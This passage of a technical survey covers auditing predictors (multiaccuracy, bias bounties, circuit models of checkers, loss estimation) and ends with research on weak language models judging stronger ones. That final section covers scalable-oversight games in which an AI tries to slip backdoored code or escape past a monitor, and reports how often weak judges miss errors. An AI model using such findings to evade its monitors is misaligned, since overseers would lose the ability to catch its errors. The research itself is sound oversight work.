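Modenesi and colleagues also ran simulations with planted errors. When an error affected a single demographic group, the audit located it more accurately than its strongest competitor in 15 of 17 scenarios. When an error affected everyone in some region of the data, the audit did best in 12 of 15 scenarios, counting only the smaller of the two errors they tried. Subgroups learned from the predictor's residuals did better than the audit when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. The forest is unlikely to split on such a feature, so the affected cases are scattered across pockets. This is a serious weakness, because marking people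 down for something unrelated to the outcome is a clear form of discrimination. Comparing named groups within pockets can catch this kind of error, but only if somebody has named the right attribute.

### Bias bounties

People can also propose subgroups one at a time. Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, and in 2022 Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth proposed a similar scheme for predictors, called a bias bounty. An entrant submits a subgroup together with a model that predicts better for its members. The organiser checks the claim on held-out records and, if it is true, uses the new model for that subgroup.

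If a submission lowers the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 on a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population, the error over the whole population falls by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. If the organiser accepts only submissions that lower the overall error by at least 0.001, and that error starts at 0.25 or less, the organiser can accept at most 250 submissions. If an update worsens the predictions for an overlapping subgroup that an earlier entrant had improved, restoring the earlier predictor on that subgroup lowers the overall error again.

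Every successful submission also contains a test. Let g(x) be 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, let h be the new model, and take the weight w(x) = g(x)(h(x) − p(x)). Expanding the squares gives

E[g(x)(y − p(x))²] − E[g(x)(y − h(x))²] = 2E[w(x)(y − p(x))] − E[w(x)²].

The left side is the drop in overall error. Since E[w(x)²] cannot be negative, the test's advantage is at least half of that drop, or 0.001 in the example. If a test has advantage ε, applying the audit loop's update to everyone produces a submission that lowers the error by at least ε². A bounty is thus an audit whose test class grows with each proposal. Entrants may use any method, including a learning algorithm, but a person who notices that the predictor fails night-shift workers can enter without using an algorithm.

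The guarantee a bounty provides once submissions stop depends on who took part. If night-shift workers never heard about it, their subgroup may never have been submitted. The organiser also needs more held-out records than for a fixed list of the same length, because entrants can use each verdict to fit their next submission to the held-out data.

### Subgroups without a meaning

One objection to computed subgroups is that every imperfect predictor fails some group. Kearns and colleagues note that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, and they compare this to overfitting. Hansen and colleagues doubt that calibration on groups as complex as the predictor is a meaningful requirement, because meeting it may require a perfect predictor.

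Limiting the complexity of the class answers much of this objection. Subgroup membership must depend only on the recorded features, not on the outcome. If a hundred patients have identical records and thirty of them die, no test can single out those thirty in advance. If a subgroup from a limited class still shows an error on fresh data, that is evidence of a real pattern that a better predictor could have used. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask for fairness only across large subgroups from a class of bounded VC dimension. The objection becomes stronger again as the class approaches the complexity of the predictor.

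A subgroup can also look meaningless because the records lack the attribute that explains it. For example, Kim and colleagues' face auditor singled out dark-skinned women without any data on race or gender. In a table of loans, a strange combination of postcode, job and bank might pick out a minority that nobody recorded.

Even so, a computed subgroup may have no discernible meaning, so a failed test doesn't establish that anyone was wronged. Whether this matters depends on what the certificate is for. An auditor needs only the pattern of errors to decide whether a checker could tell the predictor from reality. A discrimination complaint also needs a reason why these people should not bear the error, which is easier to give for a group that people recognise. A certificate can serve both purposes by covering a computed class at one tolerance and a named list at a stricter one, since the audit-and-update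 loop can search both.

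## Are small circuits a fair model of a human checker?

Although Dwork and colleagues describe the checker as a medical board, their theorems are about circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, such as their AND or their XOR. Its size is the number of gates. Suppose a file stores a patient's age as seven bits. The patient is over 65 if the bit worth 64 is 1 and at least one of the bits worth 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 is also 1. Five gates can check this, and a sixth can combine the result with the outcome, so "over 65 and the outcome is yes" is a test of size 6. One can rewrite any program that runs for T steps as a circuit with about T log T gates, so limiting circuit size is much like limiting computing time.

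### Polynomial size and concrete size

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists describe a procedure for files of every length as a sequence of circuits, one for each number of bits d. The sequence has polynomial size if the number of gates is at most a constant times some fixed power of d. This limits how fast the circuits grow but not the size of any one of them. Even an enormous test for files of a single length belongs to some polynomial-size sequence, because the constant can be as large as necessary.

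The label "polynomial" can even be misleading at realistic input lengths. A sequence of circuits with d³ gates for d-bit files is polynomial and one with 2^(d/1000) gates is exponential, yet for files of 10,000 bits the polynomial circuit has 10^12 gates and the exponential one has 1,024. The exponential circuit becomes larger only when files exceed about 46,500 bits. A doctor reads files of a certain length in a certain amount of time, so the term "polynomial" doesn't apply to her.

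A usable certificate therefore has to specify a circuit size s and a maximum advantage ε instead of a growth rate. With s = 10^6 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees that no circuit of up to a million gates has an advantage above 0.01. The bound O(s/ε²) then gives a predictor on the order of 10^10 gates.

### The case for circuits

A certificate that holds for all circuits with at most s gates also covers a doctor if one of those circuits would reach the same verdicts as she does from the same file. This requires no theory of how people think, so she may follow a checklist, act on a hunch about two symptoms that rarely occur together, or compare the patient with one she remembers. The certificate can cover verdicts that rely on memory because a circuit can have facts built into it.

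The small-circuit model also covers people who pool their judgements. If nine reviewers each use a method that would fit into 100,000 gates, a majority vote adds fewer than a hundred gates, so a certificate for circuits of a million gates covers the whole panel. A list of named subgroups doesn't guarantee this, because it may not include their combinations. No fixed size limit s allows unlimited combination, since joining two tests of a million gates each takes two million and one gates. But the sizes only add up, so combining a fixed number of polynomial-size tests always gives another polynomial-size test.

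Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, suggest that circuits of limited complexity can model an expert with "bounded rationality", meaning a limited capacity to reason. They ask whether an expert's predictions add anything to what a class of models can extract from the data. If the class contains only linear models, an expert may do better by using a nonlinear rule. If it contains every circuit that could represent the expert's reasoning, an expert who still does better must know something that isn't in the data.

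That inference depends on the size limit, which Alur and colleagues do not specify. If the limit is too low, an expert who has only done more computation than the circuits can do will seem to have private information.

### Where the model fits badly

The number of gates is a poor measure of what people find difficult. A circuit needs only 999 gates to decide whether an odd number of a thousand yes/no features are "yes", while a person would have to check all thousand without a mistake. A million gates are enough to multiply two 120-digit numbers by the method taught in school, but a person doing this on paper would need 14,400 single-digit multiplications as well as the additions.

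Perception, by contrast, is easier for people than for small circuits. People can tell at a glance whether a patient looks ill. A circuit with a million two-input gates can use at most a million and one bits of its input, but a colour photograph with a million pixels has 24 million bits. Shrinking the photograph to a grey grid of 200 by 200 pixels reduces this to 320,000 bits, which leaves the circuit about three gates per bit. Nobody knows the size of the smallest circuit that does this task as well as people do, but three gates per bit is very little.

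So no circuit-size limit s fits a person. A limit high enough to cover human eyesight also allows a vast number of calculations that nobody could carry out, and lowering it enough to exclude arithmetic that people can't do would probably also exclude much of what they see.

Unlike a circuit, a person also gets tired and misreads lines. Suppose the outcome is yes exactly when an odd number of the thousand features equal 1, and the predictor outputs 1/2 for every case. A test that computes the outcome exactly has an advantage of 1/2. A person who misreads one entry in a thousand on average gets the right answer only 57% of the time, so her advantage is about 0.07. If she misreads one in a hundred, her advantage is less than one in a billion.

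Random errors make small circuits too strong a model of a human checker, not too weak. A reviewer whose judgement varies from day to day acts like a random choice among several fixed tests, and a random choice can't have a larger advantage than the best of them. A guarantee that holds against each of those tests therefore also holds against her, provided that the variation in her judgement is independent of the patients' outcomes.

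### What a wrong size costs

Suppose a million gates would be enough to reproduce a doctor's judgement, but the certificate covers all circuits of up to a billion gates. Every test she can run is still in the class, so she can't tell the predictor from reality with an advantage above ε. But at ε = 0.01, overestimating the circuit size needed to model her raises the bound on the predictor's size from about 10^10 gates to about 10^13.

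Checking such a certificate is even harder. By the same calculation as for the smaller classes, with files of 1,000 bits, about 600 billion records are enough to estimate the advantage of every million-gate test to within 0.01, and about 900 trillion are enough for every billion-gate test. Fewer might be enough, but these numbers far exceed any data set of patients, and there is no efficient way to search so many circuits. An auditor may therefore never be able to confirm the certificate from records, even though a theorem guarantees that some predictor deserves it. A class that is too large also leads her to reject predictors for faults that no person could notice, such as the pattern in a thousand features.

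Suppose the doctor's judgement would take a billion gates and the certificate covers only a million. The certificate may be correct, but it doesn't limit her advantage. If the outcome depended on whether the patient in a photograph looks ill, a predictor that always outputs 1/2 might pass every test of a million gates, yet she could expose it with an advantage close to 1/2. Nothing in the certificate indicates where she can detect more than the circuits can. When the right circuit size is uncertain, it is safer to choose one that is too large.

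### Must the predictor be larger than its checkers?

In the example with s = 10^6 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows the predictor to be about 10,000 times as large as any test it has to pass. If this were unavoidable, certifying a predictor against people would require it to be larger than they are. Several results seemed to show that it is unavoidable. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, used earlier work in cryptography to derive a lower bound on the size of multiaccurate predictors. A predictor fools a test if the test's advantage is at most ε, and they concluded that there are no "dream" predictors, which are small and fool all polynomial-size tests. By contrast, cryptographers generally believe that a small generator of pseudorandom bits can fool every efficient test.

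Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan published an argument in 2009 that explains the difficulty. For example, a predictor might be limited to a million gates, with cases of 1,000 bits, while the rule that determines the outcomes is picked at random from a family of functions that take about a billion gates. With high probability, no predictor within the limit has a correlation above 1/10 with the rule. A test that computes the rule and accepts when the outcome matches it will therefore tell real outcomes apart from those generated by any such predictor.

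In this argument, the size limit is fixed before the rule is chosen. Dwork and Tankala reversed the order in 2025. If the rule is fixed first, the predictor can have somewhat more than a billion gates, which is enough to compute the rule exactly, and then no test of any size has an advantage.

Their theorem generalizes this to any ε and any growth function G, which sets how large the tests may be for a predictor of a given size. For instance, G(s) = 10s allows tests ten times as large as the predictor. For every outcome rule, there is a size s and a predictor with at most s gates such that no test of size up to G(s) has an advantage above ε. The size s can differ from one rule to another, but it stays below a ceiling that doesn't depend on the rule. Dwork and Tankala call such a predictor a supersimulator.

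When outcomes are fair coin flips, the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is a supersimulator because no test of any size can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. The theorem gives a similar result for every rule. At some scale, even tests much larger than the predictor cannot distinguish its errors from chance.

The construction uses the audit-and-update loop with a class of tests that grows with the predictor. In each round, the auditor looks for the best test among all tests of size up to G(S), where S is the predictor's current size. An update raises the predictor's size to at most S + G(S), plus a few gates for arithmetic. Once no test of size up to G(S), for the current S, has an advantage above ε, the predictor is a supersimulator.

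The loop still ends, for the same reason as with a fixed class. The construction also rounds the predictions slightly, which lowers the guaranteed progress per update from ε² to three quarters of ε². Starting from predictions of 1/2, the loop therefore makes at most 1/(3ε²) updates, which is 5 at ε = 0.25, 33 at ε = 0.1 and 3,333 at ε = 0.01.

Dwork and Tankala compare this with a 2024 result that minimising squared error over all neural networks of a given size automatically gives multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. In both cases, accuracy can improve substantially only a limited number of times as the size increases.

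The ceiling comes from applying the growth step once per update, so it rises very fast as ε shrinks. The table's figures start from 1,000 gates and exclude the gates for arithmetic. The size of each test is the size of the circuit that computes its weight.

| Tests the predictor must fool | Ceiling on its size at ε = 0.25 | Ceiling at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the predictor | 32,000 gates | 9 × 10^12 |
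| Ten times as large | 1.6 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^37 |
| The square of its size | 10^96 | a number with 26 billion digits |

The loop may stop long before the ceiling, but nobody can know this in advance. Dwork and Tankala give the example of tests of size s^100 at ε = 0.1, for which s never exceeds n^(10^300), where n is the number of bits in a case. This is a polynomial in n, so the predictor counts as polynomial-size, although no physical computer could hold a circuit near that size. The theorem also doesn't provide the dream predictor, because each power of s may need a different predictor and the ceiling rises with the power.

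A test with more gates than the predictor can contain a copy of it, so the test can compute the prediction even if it is given only the case and the outcome. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* shows that a predictor that fools slightly larger tests is close to calibrated once its predictions are rounded to multiples of ε. If the tests are a little larger still, the predictor is also multicalibrated, and if they have room for q copies of the predictor, it passes tests that make q queries. A strong enough certificate at the lowest access level can therefore replace one at a higher level.

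The order of choices matters again for a human checker, because nobody can adjust a person's size to suit the outcome rule. Suppose a circuit of a billion gates could reproduce a reviewer's judgement. Suppose also that the loop starts from a trained model of 100 million gates, as the proof allows, and that the model must fool tests ten times its size. If the model passes at once, it fools a reviewer ten times its size. If it fails even once, the next version may need 1.1 billion gates, which is more than the reviewer's circuit has. Later versions still fool her, because the class of tests only grows, but they may be far larger than her circuit. The loop also needs the best test of a given size in every round, and no known method can find it in general.

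The theorem shows that a predictor doesn't always have to be larger than the tests it fools, and a checker with far more computing power than the predictor may still be unable to expose it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that some small predictor will fool a particular person.

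## What can tests built on a weaker model's features certify about a stronger predictor?

One can build the test class from an existing checker, such as a model weaker than the predictor, instead of guessing how large a circuit would match a checker. In computing its answer for a case x, the weaker model produces numbers called features, written φ(x). These may be the activations of one layer, a short code for a photograph, or only the model's final probability. The test class then consists of all tests whose weight is a function of φ(x) with values between −1 and 1. It represents a checker that has access only to the weaker model's features for each case and, afterwards, the outcome.

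### Errors that average out

For each value z that the features can take, let

r(z) = E[y − p(x) | φ(x) = z].

This conditional residual is the average error among cases that have the same weaker-model features, and it is positive where the predictions are too low on average. The largest advantage of any test in the class equals E|r(φ(x))|.

To prove this, suppose a test has weight g(φ(x)). All cases with features z have the same weight g(z), so the average of weight times residual over those cases is g(z)r(z). The test's advantage is therefore |E[g(φ(x))r(φ(x))]|, which cannot exceed E|r(φ(x))| because g lies between −1 and 1. A test with weight +1 where r is positive and −1 where it is negative reaches this limit. So the predictor is multiaccurate to within ε for the whole class exactly when E|r(φ(x))| ≤ ε.

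For example, suppose the weaker model only sorts patients into low, medium and high risk, with 50%, 30% and 20% of patients in the three groups. The predictor is on average 2 percentage points too low in the first group, 5 too high in the second and 10 too low in the third. The best test has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045. Errors that cancel within a group don't add to the advantage, so if the predictor were 30 points too high for half of the high-risk patients and 30 too low for the other half, no test in the class could detect these errors.

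The features determine how much the predictor's errors can cancel. If φ is the same for every case, only the predictor's average matters. If φ(x) is the whole case, nothing cancels and the limit is the average absolute error. If φ(x) is the prediction p(x), then E|r| is the expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues note this last case in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023).

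A neural network's features are usually thousands of decimal numbers, and two different cases hardly ever share all of them. The class of all functions of φ is therefore about as large as the class of all functions of x, so an auditor has to restrict it, usually to weighted sums of the features (linear probes). With φ = (a, b) in the XOR example, some function of φ exposes the predictor that always outputs 1/2, but no weighted sum of a and b does. If the weaker model computed a XOR b as one of its features, a probe could expose the predictor using that feature alone. Even probes can require a lot of data. The worst-case bound for tests that compare a weighted sum of 4,096 features with a cutoff is on the order of 41 million records at ε = 0.01.

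We can fairly easily make a predictor pass the probes by adding a weighted sum of the weaker model's features to its log-odds and choosing the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probabilities. The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight on feature j is −E[φⱼ(x)(y − p(x))], which is zero at the minimum. The corrected predictor's residuals, y − p(x), therefore have zero correlation with every feature and every weighted sum of features. Kim and colleagues proved the same for retraining a network's last layer, according to Błasiok and colleagues.

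### Does a pass show that the stronger predictor is better?

If the tests don't take the predictions as input, a predictor can pass all of them and still be less accurate than the weaker model. Suppose φ splits patients into two equal groups, with a yes rate of 80% in one and 20% in the other. A weaker model that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.16. Another predictor uses details of the file unrelated to the outcome to pick 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It outputs 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. Its average prediction matches the yes rate in both groups, so it passes. But it is wrong for 32% of patients, so its average squared error is 0.32.

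Tests that also see the prediction rule this out. The conditional residual is now an average over cases that share both φ(x) and p(x), and a pass means that its average absolute value is at most ε. Let q be any predictor computed from φ(x) and p(x), including the best one that uses φ(x) alone. Then q(x) − p(x) is the weight of a test in the class. By the identity used for bias bounties, q's squared error is lower than p's by at most twice that test's advantage, which is at most 2ε. A pass at ε = 0.01 certifies that no predictor built on the weaker model's features has a squared error more than 0.02 below the stronger predictor's.

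### Predicting the size of the errors

A checker may only want to know when to rely on the predictor, not to correct it. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies when an outside model can estimate a predictor's loss on each case better than the predictor's own probabilities can.

If outcomes occurred with the predicted probabilities, the average squared loss, (y − p(x))², on a case would be p(x)(1 − p(x)). This serves as the predictor's estimate of its own loss. Suppose the predictor gives yes a probability of 0.9 in every case, but only 60% of cases end in yes. Its estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its actual loss is 0.01 on the 60% and 0.81 on the other 40%, which averages 0.33.

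An outside model could estimate 0.33 instead. The squared difference between estimated and actual loss, averaged across cases, is 0.2112 for the predictor's own estimate and 0.1536 for the outside one, an improvement of 0.0576. Gollakota and colleagues call this improvement the outside estimate's "advantage", but "gain" avoids confusion with a test's advantage.

They distinguish levels of outside estimate by what it can use, and each level corresponds to a property of the predictor.

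| Level | What the estimate can use | What a gain exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | p(x) | A failure of calibration |
| Input-aware | p(x) and the input | A failure of multicalibration |
| Representation-aware, internal | Also numbers the predictor computes on the way to p(x) | A failure of multicalibration when tests can use those numbers |
| Representation-aware, external | Also features from another model or from human experts | A failure of multicalibration when tests can use those features |

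A weaker model's features are an external representation. If both models read the same input, the features add no information to it, but they may give the checker the result of a computation it could not do itself.

The correspondence holds for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Let H(v) be the average loss of a prediction v when outcomes really are yes with probability v. Every proper loss then has the form

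ℓ(y, v) = H(v) + (y − v)H′(v),

where H′ is the slope of H. For squared loss, H(v) = v(1 − v) and H′(v) = 1 − 2v. The predictor's own estimate is H(p(x)), so it misses the actual loss by (y − p(x))H′(p(x)), the residual times a number that depends only on the prediction. In the example, the average residual is −0.3 and H′(0.9) is −0.8. Their product, 0.24, is the difference between 0.33 and 0.09.

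Now suppose an outside estimate differs from the predictor's own by δ(x). Expanding the squares gives

gain = 2E[δ(x)H′(p(x))(y − p(x))] − E[δ(x)²].

The last term only lowers the gain, so a gain of α requires the first expectation to be at least α/2. That expectation is the advantage of a test with weight δ(x)H′(p(x)). So any successful loss estimate yields a test that distinguishes the predictor's outcomes from real ones.

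Conversely, suppose a test with weight δ(x)H′(p(x)) has advantage β, where δ lies between −1 and 1. If the correlation is negative, reversing the sign of δ makes it positive. Adding βδ(x) to the predictor's estimate then produces a gain of at least 2β² − β² = β², by the same calculation that showed the audit-and-update loop ends. In the example, δ(x) = 1 gives β = 0.24, which moves the estimate from 0.09 to 0.33 and produces a gain of exactly 0.24² = 0.0576.

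The main theorem combines the two directions for a whole class of outside estimates:

½ · (largest gain in the class) ≤ largest advantage ≤ √(largest gain in a slightly larger class).

Each test in the middle corresponds to one estimate f and has weights (f(x) − H(p(x)))H′(p(x)). The larger class also contains mixtures of each f with the predictor's own estimate. A gain of 0.02 implies that some test has an advantage of at least 0.01, but a test with an advantage of 0.01 guarantees a gain of only 0.0001. An auditor who relies on loss estimates may therefore need a lot of data to detect a modest fault.

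If a weaker model can improve on the predictor's own estimate of its loss, we can use it to correct the predictor. Some networks have a second output trained to estimate the loss of the first. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that, at the end of training, either the second output adds little to the first or the first could still be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to classifiers that decline to answer some questions. These classifiers come closer to declining exactly the right questions when they can better forecast their own mistakes.

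### The blind spot at one half

When H′(p(x)) = 0, the loss is the same whether the outcome is yes or no. For squared loss this happens at 0.5, where the loss is always 0.25. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case therefore estimates its own loss perfectly, even if every outcome is yes. The predictor in the XOR example outputs 0.5, so an outside model that computes a XOR b could predict every outcome correctly and still not improve the loss estimate. Near 0.5, a large error in the prediction still causes only a small error in the loss estimate. If the prediction is 0.55 and the true rate is 0.85, the actual loss differs from the predictor's estimate by only 0.03.

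Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.5 to the squared loss whenever the outcome is yes moves the blind spot to 0.75 without changing which prediction is best. An auditor who needs only a certificate can also avoid the problem by fitting the residuals directly.

### What experiments show about outside estimates

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theorem on two public data sets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of predictor: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. They then used four regression methods to estimate each predictor's squared loss from the input and the prediction. They measured calibration error in 13 subgroups of the first data set and 15 of the second, and took the largest error as the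 multicalibration error.

The gain rose with the multicalibration error. With a neural network as the loss estimator, the gain was also larger in subgroups where the predictor was worse calibrated. This pattern was clear for naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the gain was negligible even within subgroups. The paper plots these results but reports no correlation coefficients. The results support using ordinary regression as an audit, but all the outside estimates were input-aware, so the experiments don't test the use of another model's features.

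In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. For one target model, Qwen-3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, the outside activations came from three models with 7 to 9 billion. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. On three sets of factual questions, probes using the best outside activations scored 0.006 to 0.014 higher than probes using Qwen's own, but the differences were not statistically significant.

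This is partly because the models tend to fail on the same questions. In the main experiment, which used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe can therefore do well by recognising which questions are hard for the outside model. On questions that only one model got right, Qwen-3-32B's own activations had a small advantage on two of the three factual sets (0.022 and 0.015) and none on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, also found that models had no systematic advantage in predicting their own correctness.

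The smaller models' features thus contain much of the available information about when a larger model will fail. But Ashuach and colleagues compared probes only with other probes, so they did not test whether these features would produce a gain over the probabilities that the larger model gave its answers. If those probabilities are already low on hard questions, a weaker model that recognises hard questions adds nothing.

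### Why a well-trained predictor often passes

Suppose a predictor outputs the average outcome among cases that share some set of features, and those features determine φ(x). Its errors then average to zero in every group that φ can distinguish, so no test built on φ has any advantage against it. Real predictors rarely meet this condition, but training that minimises squared error moves them towards it, because correcting for a test with advantage β lowers the squared error by at least β², as in the audit-and-update loop.

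Błasiok and colleagues turned this into a theorem about neural networks. Their tests are those that a network with k nodes can compute from the case and the prediction. Correcting an n-node predictor with such a test gives a network with n + k + 2 nodes. If the best network of that larger size has a squared error at most α below that of the best n-node network, then the best n-node predictor fails no test by more than √α. The lowest possible error is at most 1 and never rises with size, so at most (k + 2)/α values of n are unlucky, meaning that adding k + 2 nodes lowers it by more than α. If training only gets within τ of the lowest possible error for n nodes, this bound becomes √(α + τ).

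For tests with 1,000 nodes and a tolerance of 0.01, there are at most about 10 million unlucky sizes, so a network whose size is chosen at random up to a billion nodes has at most about a 1% chance of being unlucky. But a test built on a weaker model must first compute that model's features, so the test's node count, k, includes nearly the whole model. If the weaker model has a million nodes, the bound on unlucky sizes rises to 10 billion. At this tolerance, the theorem is informative only for predictors more than about 10,000 times the size of the weaker model.

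The stronger network may already compute similar features, in which case a correction would take only a few extra nodes. This is plausible for two language models trained on similar text, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network close to the best of its size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Penalizing size in the training objective removes the unlucky sizes at which the guarantee can fail, but not the other assumptions. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically makes a network fair.

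There is evidence that language models can meet the weakest level, calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this is because training leaves no "easy wins". If answers given with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that a simple measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the loss when one rescales the model's probabilities.

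### Where a weak checker still finds errors

The argument from training loss stops applying once developers train a model on a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences between answers, an objective that is not a proper loss. Reasoning step by step before answering also broke calibration on mathematics. It made base models underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

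*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured the effect of instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, on six pairs of models. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1, and by 15.8 in total when the chat format was also used. This error is, by the conditional-residual fact, the largest advantage of any test that sees only the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. A checker with a record of right and wrong answers could therefore detect the miscalibration even if it could not answer any of the questions itself.

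A change in the distribution of cases can have the same effect. Suppose that at the hospitals that supplied the training data, 20% of patients with a certain sign have a disease, and the predictor has learned this rate. At a new hospital the rate is 35%, and 10% of patients have the sign. If the weaker model has a feature for the sign, a test based on that feature has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 at the new hospital. To detect this, the hospital needs only enough records to estimate one average.

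If the predictor's developer could also train on the records used for corrections, holding them back can give worse multicalibration than training on all the records and calibrating in the ordinary way. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note this for some benchmarks.

External features help most when they contain information the predictor never received. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses the model may have less computing power than the developer, but it has the patients' histories and its doctors' observations. Even a predictor that is multicalibrated for complex functions of the X-ray can fail a simple test that uses this extra information.

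A test built on a weaker model's features can distinguish a predictor's outputs from real outcomes even when that model is far less accurate than the predictor. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of 101 fair yes/no features, and the predictor makes the best use of the first 100. The last feature matters only when the others are tied, which happens in 8% of cases, and in those cases the predictor can only output 1/2. A test with weight +1 when the last feature is yes and −1 when it is no has an advantage of 0.04. Yet a model that reads only the last feature guesses the outcome correctly 54% of the time, compared with 96% for the predictor. Błasiok and colleagues use outcomes of this kind to prove that unlucky sizes exist for predictors that can read only a limited number of features.

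## What have experiments found when weaker language models check stronger ones?

A weaker language model can check a stronger one by reading a question and the stronger model's answer, then accepting or rejecting the answer. Developers call a model in this role a judge or verifier. Here the case is the question and its answer, and the outcome is yes if the answer is correct.

Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate d is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge finds errors above chance if d is larger than f. Suppose the stronger model is right a fraction a of the time and gives every answer that same probability of being correct. Rejected answers make up (1 − a)d + af of the total. By the model's own probabilities a fraction a of these should be correct, but the correct ones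 make up only af of the total. The difference is

a(1 − a)(d − f),

which is the advantage of a test that picks out the rejected answers.

A judge can beat chance even when its acceptance adds little evidence that an answer is right. If 90% of answers are right (a = 0.9) and the judge rejects 30% of the wrong ones (d = 0.3) and 10% of the right ones (f = 0.1), its advantage is 0.018. A quarter of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with a tenth of all answers, but 8% of the answers it accepts are still wrong. To bring that down to 5% with the same false-alarm rate, the judge would have to reject about 57% of the wrong answers.

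### Weak judges of strong models

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran an early large test. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the stronger model, and the weaker judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, all now several generations old. The test used 128 questions from each of nine data sets. Each question had two possible answers, and the data sets' answer keys determined which was correct. In one arrangement, the stronger model chose an answer and argued for it, and the judge could ask it questions before deciding. The judges accepted wrong choices as often as right ones, so d and f were about equal, and a developer who trained the stronger model on these verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. In debate, where a second copy of the model argued for the other answer, the judges noticed wrong choices much more often.

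The stronger model in that experiment was trying to persuade, but weak judges also have trouble when they only have to check a written solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check each step of solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three verifiers in one comparison, labelled almost everything "Correct" and could not identify the errors in stronger models' solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better verifiers, but they found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. If a verifier accepts nearly every step, its approval is little evidence that a solution is right.

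*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the wrong solution reads like a right one. When more capable models wrote the solutions, verifiers accepted nearly all of the correct ones but also missed more of the wrong ones. Verifiers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors than they caught in tests on a weaker model.

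### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap between the two models. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

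1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how the ratings in each game rise with general capability.

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight across a gap of 400 points in general capability. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed.

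| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general capability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Helps the Guard, not the Houdini | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Helps both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Helps the Guard, hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

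Nesting helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Suppose both ratings rise by one point for each point of general capability, and a Guard is rated 400 points above an equally capable Houdini. If the Houdini's general capability is 400 points higher than the Guard's, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the Guard's advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

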